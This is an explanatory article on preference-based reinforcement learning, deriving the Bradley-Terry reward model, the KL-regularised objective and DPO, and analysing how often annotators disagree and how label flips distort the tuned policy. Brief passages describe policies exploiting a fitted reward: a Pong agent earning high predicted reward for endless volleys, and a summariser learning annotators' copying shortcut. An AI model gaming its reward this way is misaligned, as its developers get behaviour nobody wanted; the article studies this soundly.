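# Preference-based reinforcement learning from noisy and differing human comparisons

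## How is a policy tuned from human comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system from judgements of which of two outputs is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to get more. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule for calculating that reward. Few people could specify in code what makes a summary useful, but most can read two summaries and pick the better one. Preference-based methods turn many such choices into a training signal. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

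The policy is the system being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the output is a response, and for a robot controller, the situation is the sensor readings and the output is a movement. A comparison is one person's judgement of which of two outputs is better, and the person who makes it is called an annotator.

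*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second answer. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

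### From video clips to language models

The modern form of the method comes from control tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players without showing them the score. An annotator watched two clips lasting one to two seconds each and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. While the policy produced new behaviour, the system sent pairs of clips to annotators, and a neural network learned to predict a reward that would explain all the choices so far. The policy trained on this predicted reward.

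With 700 human comparisons per task, this method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved on most games, but the Qbert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

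Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. On Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The fitted reward was reasonably accurate only for behaviour like what people had already judged. Once the policy began to behave differently, it could earn a high predicted reward for something nobody wanted.

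Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked annotators to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, having found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores and that comparisons were almost as useful. After tuning on 5,000 such choices about positive sentiment or vivid description, people preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. On summarisation, with 60,000 choices, the policy learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some annotators may have used it as a quick check for accuracy, in which case the policy learned their shortcut as well as their preferences.

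Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the recipe that most later work starts from. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and a pretrained language model (GPT-3) learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. A second network learned to predict the choices.
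3. The imitation-trained model generated fresh responses, the second network scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the model towards higher scores.

Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The algebra in the next few pages covers the second and third steps.

### From comparisons to a reward

The second network is the reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives output y a score, called its reward, in situation x. Nobody observes this score directly. To infer it, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

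P(A chosen over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice. If the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 4.6, it has a 99% chance. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

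The formula depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot show whether two responses are both good or both bad. Some authors also multiply the gap by a factor κ, the choice sharpness, which represents how reliably a person picks the option they value more. A higher κ cannot be distinguished from a larger gap using comparisons alone, and the standard formula sets κ to 1.

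Fitting the reward model means finding the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the loss

loss(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

over all comparisons in the data. A pair adds little to the loss if the chosen output already has a much higher reward, and a great deal if the order is wrong. As Liu and colleagues point out, when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. In practice the features come from a pretrained language model. Engineers remove its last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number.

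Suppose annotators compare responses A and B to one prompt many times and choose A in 90% of cases. If Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the average loss is −0.9 log σ(Δ) − 0.1 log σ(−Δ), and its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.9. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero, at σ(Δ) = 0.9. The odds e^Δ are then 9 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 9, about 2.20.

### From a reward to a policy

It would be risky to tell the policy simply to maximise the fitted reward, for the reason that the Pong experiment made plain. The standard objective adds a price for moving away from the reference policy, written π_ref, which is the policy before preference tuning:

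maximise over π:  average reward of outputs drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over outputs that the tuned policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the tuned policy puts probability on outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce. The KL weight, β, sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is trustworthy and preserves some variety in the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their annotators judged only style.

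This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, π_opt, multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any one prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

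In the example, dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels Z(x). If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the tuned policy makes A exp(2.20/β) times as likely as B, or 9^(1/β) times.

| β | Odds of A against B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The tuned policy thus matches the annotators' 90% only at β = 1. A weaker penalty makes it favour the majority's choice more strongly than the annotators did, and a stronger penalty makes it favour that choice less. The result also depends on the reference policy. If that policy had favoured B by 4 to 1, the tuned policy would favour A by about 20 to 1 at β = 0.5, but at β = 2 it would still favour B, by 4 to 3. As β approaches zero, the probability of the output with the highest reward approaches 1, however small its lead. In *From RLHF to Direct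 Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this preference collapse, because the policy then no longer reflects the minority's choices.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. RLHF instead approaches the solution by trial and error. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the policy generate responses, scores each one by its reward minus β times the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting the size of each step. This works, but it requires keeping several large networks in memory and generating text throughout training.

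### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or trial and error. The derivation uses only the formulas above.

Take the exact solution, take the logarithm of both sides, and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

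Every reward function can therefore be read off from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from the term with Z(x). That term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and in the gap the term cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π_opt(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β log( π_opt(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

Now put this gap into the reward model's loss, and replace the unknown π_opt with the policy π in training. The result is the DPO loss:

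loss(π) = − average of log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

Every term in the loss is computable, since a language model assigns a probability to any given response. In the running example, the loss is lowest when the difference inside σ equals 2.20. With β = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, this requires log odds of 4.39 between A and B, which again corresponds to odds of 81 to 1.

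Each training step on the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the policy's implied reward strongly disagrees with the label, and close to zero when it agrees by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But if the label is wrong and the policy is right, the update goes in the wrong direction and the weighting makes it large.

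In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds, data is plentiful and the network is flexible enough. In practice, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF keeps generating new responses and scoring them. Raheja and Pochhi add that the KL penalty in DPO holds only at the final solution and does not restrain the policy during training, which they see as one reason why DPO overfits more easily. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

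### Two assumptions

In the example, annotators chose A 90% of the time, which could happen in several ways. All the annotators may find A somewhat better but waver, all may firmly prefer A but mislabel a tenth of the comparisons, or nine in ten may firmly prefer A while the tenth just as firmly prefers B. The loss depends only on the pooled rate, so in each case the fitted gap is 2.20 and, at β = 0.5, the tuned policy favours A by 81 to 1. But in the second case the gap reflects how often annotators make mistakes, and in the third it doesn't match any annotator's actual preference.

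The standard derivation excludes the last two situations by assumption. Its first assumption is that one reward function explains everyone's preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that if each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, the mixture does not, in general, follow any single one. Ouyang and colleagues, whose contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, said their procedure captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

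The other assumption is that departures from the shared reward are independent random error. An annotator may pick the lower-reward output, but each choice is a separate draw from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and such errors become extremely rare as the reward gap widens. Early on, Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer, so they built in a 10% chance that an annotator responds at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the correction is the same as a flip rate ε (the probability that a label is reversed) of 5%. In the example, it raises the reward gap from 2.20 to ln 17, about 2.83, and the odds at β = 0.5 from 81:1 to 289:1.

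The comparisons are probably not independent either. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking task were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit. Errors can also lean in the same direction, as when a tired annotator keeps picking the longer answer without reading either one. Adding more of those labels strengthens the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

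The two assumptions fail for different reasons, and fixing one failure can make the other worse. Labels that misreport what the annotator prefers should count for less. But a label is correct if the annotator really does prefer the option they chose, and a method that discounts it as noise removes that person's view from the data.

### Human comparisons in 2026 training

Policies are now tuned with other signals as well as human comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with an edition dated November 2026) describes RLHF as one component of a longer process and places most of the current innovation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, a program checks the output, with no annotator or Bradley-Terry model involved. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the method's main domains as mathematics and coding, where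 an answer can be checked against a known solution.

Comparisons are still used where there is no single right answer, as with tone, clarity or the better of two poems, but people no longer supply all of them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model picks the better response, often using a written list of principles. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's book also gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse, because a model is consistent but its quirks recur throughout the dataset.

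A newer alternative is the rubric, a list of criteria against which a language model scores each response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without verifiable rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers can also convert rubric scores into preference labels and train on them with DPO, using the loss derived above.

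It is hard to tell from outside how much human data the leading companies still use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they carry it out. Lambert thinks that cheaper substitutes have not completely replaced human data, and that much of the industry regards it as a competitive advantage. That may help explain why so little of it is public. Very few open models come with their human comparisons and an account of how the developers collected them. Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples.

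## How often do human comparisons conflict, and can the data say why?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses choose differently roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Researchers often call this disagreement noise, and they use the same word when labels contradict an expert, a reward model or a known task score. These quantities differ from each other and from the flip rate ε, the probability that a label reverses what the annotator prefers. Measuring ε would require knowing what each annotator really prefers, and usually the only evidence of that is the label itself.

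### Agreement between annotators

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time and disagreed 28.6% of the time. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, so 42.2% had some disagreement. This second disagreement rate is higher because one dissenter is enough to break unanimity, and it would rise further with a larger panel.

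Agreement also depended on the topic. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation, 0.48 on science and technology, 0.37 on daily life, and 0.35 on the arts.

The study treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, which is probably too low. The limit is 71.4% only if every contested pair splits the experts evenly. If every pair split them 83 to 17, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 83% of the labels.

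*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier summarisation project in which researchers agreed with their hired annotators 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors later agreed with one another at a similar rate, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

Much of the conflict is over whether two responses are tied. In an experiment from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged whether one response was better than, worse than or as good as another. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their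 disagreements one chose a tie and the other picked a winner. That study had dropped a sixth annotator for agreeing too little with the rest, which raises measured agreement whether the person was careless or had different tastes.

When an interface has no tie option, someone who would have called a tie has to choose one option, so a mild difference of opinion can look like a direct contradiction.

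How strongly people disagree matters as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several judgements per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11%. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 24% and 15%. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so it contained less conflict than the annotators had produced.

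### Agreement with experts, models and task rewards

Other studies compare labels with an outside standard. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, defined noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. They collected rates from earlier work, including 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. These rates are the source of the often-repeated estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. The rates are now several years old, and many of them are for reward models and AI judges rather than people.

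Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more recent estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels conflicting with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
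| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A flag means that a label differs from a model's prediction. The prediction may be wrong, so the last column does not measure the share of wrong labels. For SHP, Gao and colleagues list an error rate of 26.3% for a reward model, treating each mismatch as the model's error. Pan and colleagues treat mismatches as label errors instead, and their figure is almost twice as high.

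The format of the data probably also affects which samples are flagged. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues report for Anthropic's data. This suggests that each response became a separate sample. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled low, though a model that saw it alone could reasonably predict a high label. Some of the flagged samples may come from this mismatch rather than from annotators' mistakes.

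In robotics, researchers can check labels against the reward that defines the task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two datasets in which people had compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The human data contain only 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so 55% is well within the range expected from guessing and 60% is at the edge of that range.

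Yang and colleagues describe these annotations as exceptionally noisy. Careless annotation could explain this, but people may also have judged the clips by something the reward leaves out, such as how smooth the movement looked. The labels would then reflect the annotators' preferences correctly, even though they would be poor evidence about the task reward.

The appropriate standard depends on what the annotators are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Checking labels against the designers' own answers makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers. Agreement between annotators is also a sensible check in that case,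 and when there is a fact to find. When the purpose is to learn what a varied population thinks or to let it decide, Coyne argues that annotators need not agree much, and low agreement is then no sign of bad data.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes of conflict into ten types. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most frequent, contributing to the conflict in 38% of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32% respectively, and taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%.

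Unclear tasks accounted for about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In MultiPref, annotators also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Annotators can miss such errors, or notice them and differ on how much they matter.

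Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence more directly supports a weaker claim, that most disagreements concern pairs on which reasonable people could differ. An annotator with no firm view on length might choose the long answer today and the short one tomorrow. The pair would still go into the length category, even though no annotator had a lasting preference.

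Some behaviour during annotation hints at indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, while re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed.

People may also have little attachment to a choice once they have made it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the alternative and asks for an explanation. Fifty online participants each went through four swaps, and 39 of them noticed none. Some participants defended the swapped response with reasons that fitted the one they had originally picked. The original choices may still have been sincere, but the experiment calls into question asking annotators to confirm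 or explain a label afterwards, since many would confirm the opposite label just as readily.

### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

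Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change their answer. Measurement artifacts come from the procedure, for example when an annotator misunderstands the task. They suggest leaving out non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and fixing the procedure where it causes artifacts.

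Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for cases in which the same annotator had scored two nearly identical items. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which looks like a slip. A neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled preference.

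These numbers don't give an error rate for comparisons. The 44 cases were included because their scores differed, so they cannot show how often exact repeats conflict. They also record scores rather than choices, and a person whose scores drift by 30 points might still choose the same response every time in a direct comparison. PRISM participants scored answers from several models side by side, so the score for a greeting may have depended partly on the other greetings on the screen.

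In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency shifts judgements in one direction rather than averaging out. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Under either explanation, removing people for inconsistency changes the result and needs to be justified.

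### What anonymous choices leave open

Labels conflict when people make mistakes, waver, have no preference or differ in taste. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how far these causes can be distinguished using only the labels.

Take one pair, A and B, and score each answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no strict preference. The zero covers ties, refusals to answer and cases where the person finds the two impossible to compare. Each annotator has a stable type, which fixes the probabilities of the three answers. Let m be an annotator's average score, which equals the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let a be the probability of having no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population:

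- μ, the average direction, is the average of m over annotators. It runs from −1 (everyone prefers B) to +1 (everyone prefers A).
- τ, the lasting disagreement, is the variance of m between annotators. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however often each person wavers.
- α is the average of a, the share of answers with no strict preference.

Most interfaces force a choice. The model assumes that a person without a preference then picks A or B as if by tossing a fair coin. An annotator prefers A outright with probability (1 − a + m)/2 and picks it by coin toss with probability a/2, so

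P(annotator chooses A) = (1 − a + m)/2 + a/2 = (1 + m)/2

When choices are averaged over annotators, the probability of having no preference cancels out, and the share of choices for A is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous comparisons, which don't record who made them, therefore reveal only μ about the pair. A 50/50 split means that μ is zero, which can occur with at least three very different populations of annotators.

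| Population | μ | τ | α | Conflict when the same person answers twice | Share who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

An uneven split narrows the possible values of α and τ but does not determine them. An annotator's average score cannot exceed the probability of having a preference, so α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². In the earlier example, where annotators chose A 90% of the time, μ is 0.8. Lasting disagreement (τ) could then be anywhere from 0, if every annotator chooses A 90% of the time, to 0.36, if nine in ten always choose A and the tenth always chooses B. The share of answers without a preference (α) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

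More labels of the same kind do not help tell two populations apart if both have the same μ on every pair in the data. Any test based only on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This matters because the populations call for different treatment. If people waver, averaging more labels gives a better estimate of their shared tendency. If they form two firm camps, averaging hides the division, and it may be better to adapt the policy to each user. If nobody has a preference, the policy can learn little from the pair.

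### Repeat questions and an abstain option

The table suggests that asking the same person again can identify firm camps. To see how this yields τ, we can score each forced choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, and multiply two of them. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they conflict, so its average is 1 minus twice the rate of conflict.

For two different annotators, the choices are independent and each averages μ, so the product averages μ². For one annotator who answers twice, each choice averages m and the product averages m². Over the whole population, the average of m² is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. This gives

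conflict between different annotators = (1 − μ²)/2

conflict within the same annotator = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and, subtracting the second line from the first,

τ = 2 × (conflict between different annotators − conflict within the same annotator)

Wavering and coin tosses add equally to both rates and cancel. Only lasting differences between people remain.

Suppose that different annotators disagree on a pair 42% of the time, and that the same annotator, asked twice, gives conflicting answers 12% of the time. The gap is 0.30, so τ is 0.60. The 42% also gives μ² = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. If A is the more popular response, μ is 0.4 and A receives 70% of the choices. If there were no stable differences between annotators, the same split would mean that each annotator contradicted themselves 42% of the time. Stable differences therefore account for about 71% of the conflict between annotators (0.30 out of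 0.42).

The repeats still don't determine α, because different populations can produce the same rates of disagreement. In one, 73% of people lean towards A and 27% towards B, and everyone chooses the option they lean towards about 94% of the time. In another, 58% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 24% have no preference and choose either with equal probability. In both populations, two people disagree 42% of the time, and one person's repeated answers differ 12% of the time.

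Letting people answer "no preference" distinguishes these two populations. α is then the share who give that answer, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. Nobody in the first population would abstain. In the second, 24% would abstain, 58% would choose A and 18% would choose B, so μ is again 0.4.

Identifying all three numbers requires both additions, because abstentions alone are not enough either. The same 58%, 24% and 18% would appear if every annotator gave each answer with those probabilities, in which case τ would be zero.

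### Assumptions and practical limits

The derivation assumes that annotators' tendencies stay the same between the two questions, and that the second answer is independent of the first given the annotator's type. The second assumption fails when people remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are and τ too high. Changes in taste between sessions make τ too low, because people then look less consistent. The delay between questions must therefore be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that their preferences don't change.

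The fair coin is also a simplification. If people without a preference tend to pick the longer response, the forced choices mix μ and α, and the split no longer shows the average direction of real preferences. Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it makes anonymous choices most likely to be informative.

Even a perfect estimate of τ would not separate correct labels from wrong ones. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either makes a consistent error, which adds to τ if others judge differently. Someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will keep disagreeing with someone who reads it as "emotionally supportive", although both may want the same thing from a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this, so researchers have to study how people interpret the question. Conversely, a person who finds two answers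 nearly equal may sincerely choose differently on different days without either label being wrong.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated annotators who follow the model exactly. They checked whether a simple rule could decide which pairs to average, which to personalize and which to ask more about. With anonymous choices alone, the rule did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it find the pairs with lasting disagreement, and adding an abstain option let it find those without a clear preference. It reliably identified all three kinds of pair only when it had both. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real annotators behave as the model assumes.

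A single pair also needs many labels. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option. The formal guarantee requires far more. If the rule compares τ and α with fixed thresholds and the true values lie 0.1 away from them, 95% confidence in the right decision on one pair requires about 15,300 repeats and 61,300 anonymous labels. Fewer would probably be enough, but MultiPref has only four judgements per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five.

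With so few labels, a real division of opinion is hard to distinguish from chance variation in who answered. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* proposes a model that estimates the average preference and the spread of preferences separately, to decide whether a pair needs more annotators or its disagreement should stay in the data. The model worked better than a standard method on synthetic data, where the true answer was known. On a subset of the HelpSteer3 dataset, the only evidence was that two previously correlated estimates were no longer correlated.

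Estimating an average over a whole dataset takes far fewer repeated comparisons than estimating each pair separately. The formula for τ holds for every pair, so it also holds for averages over many pairs, as long as the repeated pairs are a random sample of the dataset. Repeating each of a thousand pairs once would estimate a self-conflict rate of 12% to within about one percentage point. The average would show how much of the overall conflict is lasting, but not which pairs divide people.

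### Repeat questions with real annotators

Few preference datasets allow even this, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

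The other 24 comparisons may include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. If all 24 were reversals, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If all were changes to a tie, and people forced to choose would have picked at random, the reversal rate would have been about 16%. The sample is small. A language model had also selected pairs whose answers differed greatly, so choices between ordinary pairs might be even less stable.

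People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. But rating similarity is a different task from judging preference, and on a five-point preference scale, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

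The repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot provide a value for τ, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no second person judged the same pair. Taking the missing rate of disagreement between people from another dataset does not work either. Combining a self-conflict rate of 32% with the 28.6% disagreement among experts who compared research reports would make τ negative, which is impossible for a variance.

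## What do wrong labels do to the learned reward and the tuned policy?

The flip rate ε is hard to measure, but for any assumed value, we can derive its effect on training from the formulas for the reward and the policy. The effect depends heavily on which labels flip. Uniform flips, which affect every pair with the same probability, weaken the preferences in the data without changing their direction. Feature-dependent flips, which affect some kinds of output more often than others, can give the policy a preference that no annotator has.

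### Uniform flips

Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε. The data record a win for A if an annotator chose A and the label survived, or if an annotator chose B and the label flipped. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add these two cases to get the probability of a recorded win:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

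In the running example, p is 0.9. A flip rate of 20% lowers A's recorded share to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The fitted reward gap falls from ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the tuned policy's odds in favour of A fall from 81:1 to about 8:1.

| Flip rate | Recorded wins for A | Reward gap | Policy's odds for A | A's share | Comparisons needed |
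|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 21 to 1 | 95.4% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 8.1 to 1 | 89.0% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 3.8 to 1 | 79.0% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.9 to 1 | 65.6% | 25× |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The more popular response stays ahead in the labels as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, so with enough data the reward model still ranks A above B. The policy changes little at first, but more as the flip rate grows. A's share of the policy's responses drops by about 3 points as ε rises from 0 to 10%, and by about 13 points as it rises from 30% to 40%.

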